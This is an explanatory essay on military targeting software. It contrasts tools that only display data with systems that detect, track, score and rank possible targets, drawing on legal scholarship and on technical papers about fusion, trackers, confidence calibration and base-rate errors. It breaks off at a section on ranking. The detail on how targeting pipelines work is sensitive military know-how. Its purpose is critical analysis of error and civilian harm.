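# Algorithms That Present Information and Algorithms That Provide Actionable Intelligence in Military Targeting

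## How targets are chosen and where software enters

A presentation tool is military software that shows people data, such as live video from a drone, without indicating which person or object is a target. An actionable-intelligence system processes data to identify, track, score or rank particular possible targets, in time and in enough detail for someone to act. For example, it might mark one vehicle in the drone video as a missile launcher and put it first in a queue.

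A commander can keep the formal power to approve or refuse a strike with either kind of software. People disagree about how much that power matters once a program has picked out the target, and reports of such programs in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine have made the disagreement more pressing. Approval comes late in a long procedure, after many people and now many programs have narrowed the choice.

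### The targeting cycle

Armed forces call this procedure the targeting cycle, and countries divide it up differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the US armed services, divides it into six phases, which can overlap and repeat. The manual defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might engage, so something can count as a target long before anyone decides to attack it.

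The commander starts the cycle by stating what the operation should achieve, which kinds of target matter most, what counts as identifying one, and who may approve targets on the commander's behalf.

Intelligence analysts and targeting officers then look for things worth attacking. They begin with systems, because a single object usually matters for its role in a larger system. For an enemy's ballistic missiles, they would list the mobile launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores, weather radars, command links and roads, and ask how much the missile force depends on each and how fast the enemy could replace it. When someone singles out an object, such as one launcher, staff open an electronic folder for it and add imagery, coordinates, intelligence and legal notes.

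Target nomination, which means putting a person or object forward for approval as a target, happens at two points in the American procedure. The first nomination is only a proposal to open a folder on the person or object and do more work. In the second, the heads of the air, land and sea forces, among others, propose finished targets for attack in a given period. The second is a much bigger step, but a report that a program "nominates targets" could refer to either.

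Vetting and validation come between the two. In vetting, intelligence agencies check whether the object is what the folder describes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and advise against doing it for all targets, since that would overload the agencies. Commanders request it where they see a high risk of misidentifying the object, or where the object may serve civilians as well as the enemy's forces. The agencies' answer does not bind the commander. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) leaves vetting to the member states.

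In validation, the firmer check, a board or similar body compares each candidate target with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders that regulate when forces may open fire). Targets that pass go onto a target list, some with restrictions such as a ban on cluster munitions. Staff also keep a separate no-strike list of protected places, including hospitals, schools and embassies. In a reservation to the NATO text, the United States says its own doctrine requires intelligence, operations and legal staff all to review targets. The legal adviser, a military lawyer who should be available at every level of command, also reviews the assignment of forces to targets, but the commander makes the decisions.

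Next, specialists work out which weapon, and how many, would produce the effect the commander wants, and trained staff estimate the harm to civilians and their property. Under the manual, neither a numerical process nor a casualty estimate may settle the decision alone. If the expected harm passes a set threshold, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

In planned operations, the commander then approves, rejects or amends a draft list of targets ranked by priority. By this point, targeting officers have condensed each target's folder into a short brief, and planners present a recommended plan with their reasons. The commander can ask for more, but by default receives a summary prepared by others. If the list holds more targets than the available forces can attack, staff draw a line across it to show which ones they expect to reach. A high rank does not guarantee a strike,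 since priorities shift and urgent targets intervene, but it makes one more likely. Software that only sorts targets can therefore still affect which ones are attacked.

After approval, units plan the mission, confirm the target's identity and location, and attack. Analysts then assess the damage, including harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again.

### Planned targets and targets that will not wait

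This is what the American manual calls deliberate targeting, which covers targets that planners know about in advance. Dynamic targeting covers targets that are identified, or become reachable, during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. It has six quicker steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Suppose a drone detects what may be a missile launcher on a road. In the find step, staff decide whether it is a potential target, something harmless or something they cannot yet judge. In the fix step, they turn more sensors on it, confirm what and where it is, and estimate how long it will stay exposed. In the track step, they keep it under observation. In the target step, operations staff do most of the work of deliberate targeting in less time: they validate the launcher against the commander's guidance and the law, compare weapons, estimate civilian harm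 and obtain a decision. A unit then engages the launcher, and someone makes a first estimate of the result.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the same general standard of diligence in both kinds of targeting, but accept that a target found quickly may have less documentation. If one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, finding and fixing can happen almost together, with a much shorter approval process. In their manual, the Joint Chiefs advise commanders to settle as much as possible in advance for time-sensitive targets, the most urgent class. They also accept that in a major campaign a commander may take more risk with civilian lives to hit targets such as weapons of mass destruction quickly.

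In deliberate targeting, analysts, a validation board, lawyers and planners therefore all have a chance to catch a wrong label on a vehicle. In dynamic targeting, fewer people may check it, and they have less time. Militaries also hope to gain a good deal from software in dynamic targeting. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which combines observations by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) with a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, cites estimates that the time needed to find, recognise and analyse a target could fall from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. These estimates are forecasts of what is possible and are not based on measurements from combat. The ICRC worries that commanders will lose time they need, and notes that armies have recognised deliberate slowness, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

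### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

Validation and approval both involve legal judgements, mainly under three rules. The main treaty text for these rules is a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military targets, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. An ordinary building becomes a military objective if its location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A school with troops in it can qualify, but it may stop qualifying if the troops leave, so a correct label can go out of date.

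Precautions are the steps attackers must take, as far as feasible, to check that a target is military and to spare civilians. They include warning civilians where circumstances allow and calling off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not lawful.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule gives no formula for comparing the two, so someone has to judge whether the harm is excessive.

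The ICRC insists that a human must decide whether a target is lawful. People may use computer analyses to help them decide, and the law obliges them to consider the information available from all sources. But in the ICRC's view, a person who relies on a single program's output to conclude that an object is a lawful target has probably not met that obligation. How far these duties apply to the design and review of software is a larger legal question.

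### What software does in the cycle

By 2018, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, computers were already used in nearly every phase of the targeting cycle, though no single tool covered all of it. Analysts searched a central database that held the target lists and the no-strike list. Models traced how damage to an electricity grid would affect fuel production. Programs calculated which pairing of weapon and aircraft would do the job with the least force, and damage reports updated the databases automatically.

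Much of this software stores data, moves it or displays it. The weapon-pairing programs also produce recommendations, meaning output that proposes a decision or action as well as describing the situation. But they recommend how to attack a target that people have already chosen, and they rely mostly on physics. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human beings, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. Software can use physical laws to predict what a bomb will do to a concrete roof, but usually not to determine whether the man under it is a fighter.

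Software has since begun to help with questions that people used to answer themselves. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that these systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that people wrongly regard them as harmless aids. Their case study is Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023, so their argument depends on how reliable that reporting is.

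The American manual warns that a program that automatically pulls in weather data might pass it to people who do not know the data's weaknesses or whether a forecaster has checked it. They could then base a risky decision on wrong or outdated figures. A tool that only presents information can therefore mislead a commander even though it does not identify targets.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

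A decision-support system is software that informs a human decision but does not itself carry out an attack. Some of these systems filter and flag information, some forecast what the enemy will do, and some propose a course of action. The ICRC illustrates the two ends of this range with outputs about a vehicle. The first reports that the vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle. The second gives 85 per cent confidence that it is an enemy tank and a threat, and recommends a strike with long-range artillery. Both outputs make a claim about a particular object, but only the second recommends an action.

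An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Neither autonomous weapons nor decision-support systems require artificial intelligence. Some people count landmines as autonomous weapons, and older decision-support systems ran on rules that programmers wrote by hand.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare autonomous weapons with decision-support systems in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An autonomous weapon operates only in the phase where forces carry out an attack. Decision-support systems can be used throughout the targeting cycle, although their use for setting the overall goals of a campaign is probably still more an aspiration than a practice. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon decides in general terms,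 for instance that it may attack radars of a certain type, and the weapon finds individual radars of that type, whereas the user of a decision-support system makes a decision about a particular radar at a particular time.

The effects of a false positive, in which a system wrongly flags a person or object as a target, also differ between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore focus on limits set before launch (the types of target, the area, the duration) and on ways to intervene afterwards. Safeguards for decision-support systems depend almost entirely on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore what the system shows them.

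Blanchard and Bruun show that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons, though clear in theory, can blur. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Whether the same system counts as decision support or as an autonomous weapon depends on its settings, the rules of engagement and the orders of the day.

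Operators can also blur the distinction. Blanchard and Bruun argue that a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in all but name if operators approve whatever it proposes. Speed and system design make this more likely. The ICRC points out that a complex system can combine several analyses, each of which once involved a person, into one output, leaving the user to decide only whether to trust it. Anyone with access can check which mode a Patriot is in, but it is much harder to establish that an operator is approving proposals without scrutiny, because a click on "approve" looks the same whether or not the operator thought carefully first.

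Psychologists have names for the two ways of getting that trust wrong. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting it more than its accuracy warrants. Blanchard and Bruun quote a looser definition of automation bias, trusting automated outputs above one's own critical judgement. Because this definition leaves out accuracy, it would count an officer as biased for deferring to a program that is right more often than she is. Algorithm aversion can also do harm, since an officer who dismisses a correct warning that there are families in the building may approve a strike that kills them.

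## The distinction between presenting information and providing actionable intelligence

Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, drew the distinction between displaying information and providing actionable intelligence while studying a narrower legal question, which software, if any, states must review under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The protocol requires its parties to check the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. She made her case in a book chapter, *Article 36* (2022), available as a research paper since April 2021, according to the Asser Institute's *New publication on Article 36 and AI Decision-Support Systems* (2021).

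In January 2022 she wrote a shorter version for the ICRC's law blog. In it, she drew the distinction by asking whether a piece of military software simply displays information, as a camera feed does, or processes it and provides actionable intelligence, as target-recognition software does.

### Klonowska's display test

The question is part of a longer set of criteria for legal review. Klonowska has already asked whether people use the software in critical decisions such as targeting. To judge whether its contribution is significant, she now looks at what happens to the information before a person receives it. If the software interprets, translates or filters the information, it may significantly affect what the person decides.

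She draws a parallel with cyber operations. Her duty of review excludes spying on a network, which only collects information, but covers programs that use the information to disrupt something. The parallel is loose because a disruptive program damages the enemy's network directly, whereas target-recognition software causes harm only by influencing what its user believes.

Interpreting, translating and filtering are also different operations. Software interprets a video when it labels a shape on the road as a missile launcher, translates when it turns intercepted Russian speech into English text, and filters when it drops the hours of video in which nothing moves. Only the launcher label is a claim about a target. The English text may not mention a target, and the shortened video contains only part of the original footage.

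Under Klonowska's wording, the software must process the information and the product must be actionable intelligence. Target-recognition software meets both conditions. A translation program processes information, but much of its output is not actionable. Processing can't be enough by itself, or almost nothing would count as display, since even a thermal camera has to turn heat into shades of grey to produce a picture. The more useful condition is whether the output contains a claim about a particular person or object.

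She does not give cameras a general exemption from legal review. She cites an earlier SIPRI report, according to which even a surveillance system can need review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". A drone's camera can therefore change category when someone adds recognition software, even though the aircraft, the lens and the underlying image stay the same.

Facial recognition is another of her examples. Developers write a program that matches faces, and a military later connects it to a drone's camera and to a database of headshots of known or suspected terrorists. The drone operator then receives a possible identity along with the picture. Klonowska describes this as providing recommendations to soldiers and drone operators. She does not separate telling an operator who a man is from advising the operator what to do about him, and she treats anything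 beyond displaying information as actionable intelligence.

### Dashboards

Klonowska's later work complicates the idea that some systems only present information. For her doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), she interviewed military practitioners from the United States and the Netherlands. One chapter examines dashboards, the screens on which a headquarters combines many streams of data, using Task Force 59, a US Navy unit, as its example. Promoters describe these dashboards as a "single pane of glass" through which a commander sees the whole battlefield. Klonowska found that they depend on layers of interdependent systems involving many private companies. She concludes that dashboards shape how users think as well as what they see, and that they determine in advance what deserves attention.

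This could happen in two ways. First, a dashboard may display conclusions generated by other software without making this obvious. A red symbol on a map can look the same whether a patrol reported the vehicle by radio or a program picked it out of a satellite image. The screen appears to be a presentation tool, but part of it shows the output of an actionable-intelligence system, and nobody could tell which part without tracing each symbol back to its origin.

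A display's design can also influence a decision without making any claim about a target. Someone has to choose which map layers are visible when the screen opens, how large the symbols are and which events set off an alert. These choices direct the user's attention, and a badly designed screen could lead a commander to overlook a school. The display test can't detect this kind of influence.

Klonowska also reports that militaries have trouble with confidence scores, the numbers that indicate how strongly a model favours each output. Users often find the scores frustrating. Some militaries have experimented with setting a threshold in advance, hoping that users will reject the system less often. If the program then shows only the detections above the threshold, the map gives the user no sign of a vehicle that scored just below it.

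Interviews and a case study are good evidence that dashboards can shape attention and of how they do so, but they can't establish how many decisions would have been different with a different dashboard.

### Woodcock's information and recommendation systems

Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar who worked on the same research project as Klonowska, divides decision-support software differently. In her scheme, Information systems give commanders information relevant to a decision, while Recommendation systems propose a particular decision or course of action. She places actionable intelligence in the Information group, whereas Klonowska uses the phrase for what goes beyond displaying information.

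Suppose a drone is circling above a road where a truck has stopped. The simplest software shows the commander only live video of the truck. More advanced software draws a box around the truck, labels it "missile launcher" and displays a set of coordinates. An even more advanced program might add a recommendation to hit the launcher with artillery within ten minutes.

Klonowska and Woodcock would both call the truck's labelled box and coordinates actionable intelligence. Klonowska distinguishes this from the plain video, which leaves the viewer to work out what the truck is, while Woodcock distinguishes it from the message, which advises the viewer what to do.

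The difference matters when somebody describes a real system. If an officer says that a program "only provides information", this would be true in Woodcock's sense even if the program labels missile launchers. But a listener who had learned the distinction from Klonowska would imagine a video feed and might be much more reassured than the facts justified.

Woodcock drew her distinction to suit her subject, how software affects judgements of proportionality. A program that declared an attack proportionate would be answering the legal question itself, and she considers such programs unfit for that purpose. But she thinks Information systems can also cause harm. One of her examples is software that indicates how many civilians are in an area and which people there are fighters. If it wrongly labels ten farmers as fighters, the estimate of civilian harm will omit them. The commander may then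 approve an attack that a correct count would have ruled out, even though the software recommended nothing.

In a report published by the ICRC, the term "decision support" covers analyses, predictions and recommendations. The term is therefore too broad to show whether a commander received a picture, a claim or a piece of advice.

### Intelligence processing and target nomination

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people debating military AI criticise or defend "AI" in general, when an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another. They instead sort military systems by the job they do. Within decision support, they separate intelligence processing from the nomination or recommendation of targets.

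Intelligence processing makes large amounts of data usable. The broadest example in the paper is MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media. Some of its models detect and track vehicles and structures in images, while others search text for signs of where hostile groups are and what they intend. According to Palantir, users can set rules that trigger automatic notifications and ask the system questions in ordinary English.

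Narrower systems fall into the same group. Primer markets a program that scans intercepted audio, removes music and other interference, translates Russian speech into English and summarises it. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, has offered Ukraine a system that it says draws on two billion images from Russian social media. Nobody has specified how Ukraine uses it, but Wood and colleagues think the likely uses include identifying the dead, identifying possible enemy fighters and screening people at checkpoints.

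The leading examples of target nomination are the Israeli systems Lavender, which reportedly scores and ranks people, and Gospel, which deals with buildings and other objects. The paper also lists Titan, a truck that Palantir equips to support targeting for the US Army, but acknowledges that little is known about exactly what it does. Titan's place in the group therefore rests more on its advertised purpose than on any known output.

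This division has no category for software that only displays information, and it puts target recognition on the less worrying side. It classifies software that finds and tracks vehicles as intelligence processing, although this is Klonowska's standard example of actionable intelligence. It classifies facial recognition the same way, although she treats it as a source of recommendations.

Wood and colleagues base the distinction on what people hand over to the machine. With intelligence processing, people hand over some analytical work but can still judge whom to attack. With target nomination, they can hand over the morally serious task of choosing who might die. Even if a human makes the final decision, the way a recommendation appears on the screen may incline that person to accept it.

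In a footnote, however, the same paper accepts that both kinds of system can make the same mistakes, equally severe and equally inaccurate. The difference lies in the significance of the output. Imagine a face-matching program that wrongly matches one person in a hundred. If staff use it to identify bodies, a family may be wrongly told that a relative has died. If they use it to add names to a target list, someone may be killed because he resembles a fighter. The software and its error rate are the same in both cases, so an inspector who examined only the program could not tell whether it was presenting information or providing actionable intelligence.

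MetaConstellation also doesn't fit neatly into its group. Wood and colleagues note that it can recommend and notify as well, which they think makes it liable to become a core contributor to strikes. Another weakness of the term "nomination" is that it covers two very different steps in the American procedure. A program that suggests names for further research and one that fills the next day's strike list would both be nominating targets.

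### Four stages of automation

An older scheme comes from engineering and is not specific to war. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) aims to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. It names four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each one to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper also points out that automation changes what people do, as well as replacing some of it.

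For the truck, acquiring information means steering the drone, pointing the camera and sending the video. Analysing it means working out that the truck is a missile launcher and perhaps where it will go next. Selecting a decision means choosing an artillery strike rather than waiting or doing nothing. Carrying out the decision means firing, which is the only stage that decision-support systems do not perform.

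This model is useful because it allows a separate answer for each function. Suppose a program does nearly all the analysis and leaves the selection entirely to the commander. The commander can truthfully claim to make the decision, but the program now works out what the truck was, which a person used to do. A simple division between systems that decide and systems that assist would miss that change.

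In the model's terms, Klonowska's line falls roughly between acquiring information and analysing it, and Woodcock's between analysing it and selecting a decision. The fit is imperfect because Klonowska lists filtering among the operations that take software beyond display, although filtering seems to belong with acquisition, since it controls which data reach the user.

### Six outputs in the four schemes

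The placements below are inferences from each author's definitions and examples, since none of them classified this exact set of outputs. "Raw video" means an unmarked live feed, a "fused map" combines data from several sources, and the "ranked list" orders people or objects by a score that software calculates.

| Output | Klonowska | Woodcock | Wood and colleagues | Parasuraman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
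| Raw video | Display | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme, as input for processing | Acquiring information |
| Fused map | Display if it only overlays data; otherwise depends on what the software adds | Information | Intelligence processing | Acquiring and analysing information |
| Detected vehicle | Actionable intelligence | Information | Intelligence processing | Analysing information |
| Tracked person | Actionable intelligence | Information | Intelligence processing | Analysing information |
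| Ranked list | Actionable intelligence | Information, or Recommendation if the order is an order of attack | Target nomination | Analysing information, or selecting a decision if the order is an order of attack |
| Proposed strike | Actionable intelligence, with no separate class for advice | Recommendation | Target nomination or recommendation | Selecting a decision |

The four schemes agree most at the two ends, and none would put raw video in the same class as a proposed strike. All four also keep detection and tracking together, though under different names. They disagree mostly about what else belongs with them. Klonowska groups a detected vehicle with a proposed strike, whereas Woodcock groups it with a fused map.

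Fused maps are hard to classify because the term covers very different products. One map might overlay the self-reported positions of friendly units on a weather chart. Another might show a vehicle because a program inferred that a radar echo and a phone signal both came from it. The user sees a single symbol in either case, but the symbol on the second map depends on an inference that could be wrong. If the vehicle is a possible target, that symbol effectively gives the target's location.

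An analyst may pick out a man in a crowded market as a suspected enemy and use software to track him. The software then identifies a man entering a house as the man from the market, but it does not assess whether he is an enemy. If it has confused two people in the crowd, it attaches the analyst's suspicion to a stranger. Its output is actionable even though a human supplied the suspicion, because it gives the current location that a strike requires.

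Classification schemes disagree most about ranked lists, and small changes can move a list from one class to another. If analysts have compiled a list of names and a program shows them in alphabetical order, the program is only presenting information. If the program sorts the names by its own estimate of how likely each person is to be a fighter, its output includes a claim about each of them. If it also recommends that forces attack the top twenty first, it is giving advice. The last two cases can be hard to separate in practice, because staff who are short of time may work down any ranked list from the top. Wood and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating this kind of ranking as nomination. Their approach fits how people may use such a list, but it also puts an estimate of who someone is and a proposal to kill him in the same category.

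### Three kinds of output

Klonowska and Woodcock each draw a useful distinction, and keeping both requires treating presentation, actionable intelligence and recommendation as three separate categories. These terms are safer to apply to outputs than to products, because a single product such as MetaConstellation can generate all three.

On this reading, raw video is presentation, and so is a fused map that only overlays data. A detected vehicle, a tracked person and a list ranked by score are actionable intelligence. A symbol on a map is too, if it is based on software's conclusion about a possible target. A proposed strike is a recommendation, and so is a ranked list if its order is a proposed order of attack. Filtering that involves no conclusion about a target is presentation, even though Klonowska would count it as processing and it can hide something important.

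The dispute is over the boundary between presenting information and providing actionable intelligence. A proposal to strike is clearly advice, and the commander knows it can be accepted or refused. When software draws a box around a truck, it doesn't recommend an action, and the commander still has the whole decision to make, but the software has already classified the truck.

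## What software does to data between a video feed and a ranked target list

In an invented example, a drone films three lorries on a road that passes under a railway bridge, and one of them may be a mobile missile launcher. Before a commander considers a strike, software could display the video, combine it with other sources, detect and track the vehicles, identify one, score it, rank it against other possible targets and propose a way to attack it. A single product may do most of this. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, lists computer-vision detections, target management and generative AI among the American system's functions.

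Each of these operations leaves something out and depends on choices that people made before the drone took off. A commander who looks only at the final list can't see those choices.

### Display and fusion

Even live video is selective, because the operator sees only what lies in front of the camera, at the zoom the crew has chosen. Engineers set the resolution and frame rate in advance, and the drone usually compresses the video to fit its radio link, which blurs small objects. The usual error is to leave something out, such as a family in a courtyard just outside the frame.

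Fusion combines reports from several sources into one picture. Suppose a radar has picked up a moving object on the road and a listening post has located a radio transmitter nearby. The software converts both reports to the same map and clock, then checks whether they are close enough in place and time to have come from one object. If they are, it merges them into a single symbol, usually nearer to the position that the more precise sensor gave. Somebody has to set the largest gap that counts as a match. If the radio position is accurate only to within 300 metres, the transmitter could be in any of the three lorries, or in a farmhouse beside the road. The software assigns the transmitter to one lorry, and the merged symbol does not show that the match was uncertain.

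Fusion can also make weak evidence look strong. If a patrol's report enters the system once directly and again through an intelligence summary, the software may count it as two independent sightings.

Software can also lack data that a unit already holds. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found that much of the data decision-support software would need to help with ammunition supply and air planning was in slides and spreadsheets held by individual units. If the same is true of reports about the road, an empty stretch of map could mean that nothing is there or that nobody has connected the software to the unit that has the reports.

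Comparing sources catches some mistakes. Suits (2020), in *AI software prototype expedites Army sensor, shooter capabilities*, quotes a US Army intelligence adviser who wanted software to flag its own data as doubtful if it showed a tank on water. Such a check works when the map contradicts the label, so it would not catch an ordinary lorry mislabelled as a launcher, since both belong on roads.

### Detection

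A detector searches each frame for the kinds of object it was trained to recognise. *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of the field (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), defines a detector's output as a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. For the three vehicles, this might be "lorry, 0.91", "lorry, 0.88" and "missile launcher, 0.64". The data used in later steps leaves out anything outside the boxes, such as the people standing at the roadside.

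People train a detector by drawing boxes on thousands of pictures and naming what is inside them. The computer then repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a neural network until its boxes and labels come close to theirs. Older military software did not learn from examples. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) mentions programs that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A user can check that formula by hand, but can't do the same for a trained detector that tells a launcher from a crane lorry, because nobody wrote down a rule for telling them apart.

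A detector can report only the categories in its training labels. If the labellers had no category for crane lorries, the detector may label one a launcher because both carry something long on the back. Deshmukh and colleagues also list incomplete labels and inconsistent labelling rules among the reasons detectors fail in new settings.

Many detectors work in two stages, first proposing regions that might contain an object and then labelling each region. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that if the first stage misses an object, no improvement to the second can recover it. A launcher under a camouflage net may therefore never receive a score, in which case an operator won't find it even among the low-scoring detections.

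For objects that do get a score, someone sets a threshold, the lowest score that the system will pass on. The possible launcher, at 0.64, appears on the screen if the threshold is 0.60 but not if it is 0.70. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer launchers but produces more false alarms. No setting avoids both errors, so the choice depends on which error matters more to the people making it.

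Developers usually choose the threshold using pictures similar to the training set, so it may not suit another place. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an earlier test in which researchers tuned a detector's thresholds on one collection of street scenes and ran it on another, where most of its errors were missed objects. That test concerned driverless cars, but a drone unit that moves from desert to forest faces the same difficulty. Missed objects are harder to notice than false detections because nothing appears on the screen.

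### Tracking

A detector processes each frame separately, so its output doesn't show whether a lorry in one frame is the same lorry in the next. A tracker links detections of the same vehicle across frames and gives each vehicle a number.

Chou, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking*, built a tracker for drone video that shows how this works. For each vehicle it is already following, the program predicts the next position from the last known position and speed. It then compares that prediction with the new detections in three ways: how far the new box is from the predicted position, how much the two boxes overlap, and how similar the vehicle looks. Each comparison gives a distance, where zero is a perfect match, and the program adds them up:

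cost = 0.5 × motion distance + 0.1 × overlap distance + 0.4 × appearance distance

It chooses the pairings with the lowest total cost and rejects any pairing that costs too much.

Chou and colleagues chose those three weights by trying several combinations on the same videos they used to report their results, which they acknowledge may make the tracker look slightly better than it is. Their other settings matter as much. The program ignores detections that score below 0.30, confirms a new track after three matches in a row, and deletes a track after 30 consecutive frames without a match (one second at 30 frames a second). They also preferred losing a vehicle to confusing it with a similar neighbour, though a team building a tracker for pursuit might choose differently.

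After this step, the software represents a lorry as a numbered box with a path and a short numerical summary of its appearance. The summary is often poor because a vehicle seen from a drone may cover only tens of pixels.

When the three lorries come out on the other side of the bridge, the tracker may correctly give each its old number. But it may also treat one as a new vehicle and lose its history, or give the second lorry the first one's number. The last error is the most dangerous, because any suspicion about the first lorry now applies to the second, and the path looks unbroken on a map.

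How often a tracker changes an object's identity depends heavily on the program. Chou and colleagues ran six trackers with the same detector on 20 test sequences and counted between 139 and 941 identity changes per tracker. They also tested the trackers on two other videos, each showing three vehicles passing under a bridge. In the second video, the tracker with only 139 changes on the main test changed the numbers of all three vehicles. Two videos are too few to rank the trackers, but they show that a tracker that does well overall can still do poorly in one kind of scene. *HDST-GNN* (2026) reports that the same tracker also changed identities frequently after pedestrians were partly hidden, and among vehicles when the drone changed altitude.

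### Identification and scoring

Tracking software follows a lorry without establishing which lorry it is or who is driving. Identification software turns a picture, such as one of the driver's face, into a list of numbers and searches a database for the most similar list. If the similarity passes a threshold, the software reports a match.

The database contains only the people its owners chose to include. If the driver isn't among them, the nearest entry is always someone else, and only the threshold prevents a false match. False matches become more likely as the database grows. Suppose that any comparison between two strangers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a false match. Searching 10,000 faces for someone who isn't in the database then has about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false match, if the comparisons are independent. The operator may see only the best match,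 and not the others who scored almost as well.

Scoring estimates something a camera can't record directly, such as whether the driver belongs to a missile unit. The software bases its estimate on features, which are measurable facts it treats as clues. A hypothetical scheme might give three points for each visit to a known depot, two for each call to a known member of the unit and one for a recent change of address. Developers can choose these weights or let software derive them from past cases that analysts have labelled. If the analysts counted cooks and mechanics as members of the unit, the software will learn to give cooks and mechanics high scores.

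The typical error here is to treat contact with an armed group as membership of it. A civilian who repairs lorries visits the depot and telephones the drivers, and may score higher than a fighter who stays off the phone. Wood and colleagues list phone calls, messaging data, social-media links and frequent changes of address among the reported inputs to Israel's Lavender system, but people in a war also change address because their homes have been bombed.

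A score also omits the reasons behind it. The mechanic and a fighter could both have 14 points for entirely different reasons, and a reviewer who sees only "14" can't tell which reasons are weak.

### Why a confidence score need not be the chance of being right

Many systems present scores as percentages, so people may read "84 per cent launcher" as an 84 per cent chance that the object is a launcher. This reading is correct only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 84 per cent of the objects it scores at about 84 per cent are labelled correctly.

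Nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that. An image classifier first computes a raw number, which can be any size, for each label. A standard formula called softmax then raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. If the raw numbers are 4 for launcher, 2 for lorry and 1 for bus, launcher gets about 84 per cent. If training had produced a network with raw numbers twice as large, the order of the labels would be the same but launcher would get about 98 per cent.

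*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) makes this point about image classifiers and gives an example of one whose scores lie too close to zero and one. The scores must also add up to one, so the classifier has to divide that total among the labels it was trained on, even when the picture shows something that has no label, such as a combine harvester.

Developers can measure how far a model's confidence scores differ from its accuracy by grouping outputs by score, comparing each group's average score with the share that were correct, and averaging the gaps. They can then rescale the scores to close the gaps, but the correction may not last when conditions change. *RoboJev* (2026) tested a model that judges from images whether a robot has completed its task. The average gap was about 3 percentage points in a familiar setting and about 15 in unfamiliar settings. The scores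 in the unfamiliar settings were often too low, so lowering every score to correct for overconfidence isn't a safe fix.

Calibration can also improve without accuracy improving. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a test on foggy street scenes in which rescaling the detector's confidence scores made them better match how often it was right, although fog still made it worse at locating objects.

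Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the probability that an object fits a label. A 90 per cent chance that the object is a launcher does not mean a 90 per cent chance that it is a lawful target, since it could be a decoy, a wreck or a launcher that now belongs to friendly forces.

### An invented example with rare targets

A score also depends on how common targets are among the people or objects the software examines. In an invented population of 100,000 people, 1,000 are lawful targets. A scoring system flags 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

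The system correctly flags 900 lawful targets. It also flags 5 per cent of the 99,000 people who are not lawful targets, which adds 4,950 false positives. Only about 15 per cent of the 5,850 people it flags are therefore lawful targets.

In general, if b is the share of the population who are targets, c the share of targets that the system catches and f the share of other people it wrongly flags, then

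share of flags that are right = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is 0.01, c is 0.9 and f is 0.05. When b is small, the second part of the sum makes up most of the total, because a small percentage of a very large group is still a lot of people. Reducing f therefore helps greatly. If the system wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others, there are 990 false positives and about 48 per cent of the flags are right, which is three times the share when f is 0.05 but still slightly under half.

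The developers could truthfully describe the original system in much more flattering terms. They could say it classifies about 95 per cent of the population correctly, since it is right about 900 targets and 94,050 other people. A program that flagged nobody would be right about 99 per cent. If they tested the system on 1,000 targets and 1,000 other people, it would flag 900 of the targets and 50 of the others, so about 95 per cent of its flags would be right. The same software is used in the war, but targets make up only 1 per cent of the population there, compared with half of the test group.

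A buyer should therefore ask how many targets the test data contained and how many the real population is likely to contain, although the second number is usually a guess. The example also assumes that everyone is either definitely a target or definitely not one, but civilians can lose and regain their protection from attack.

### Ranking and the people below the cut

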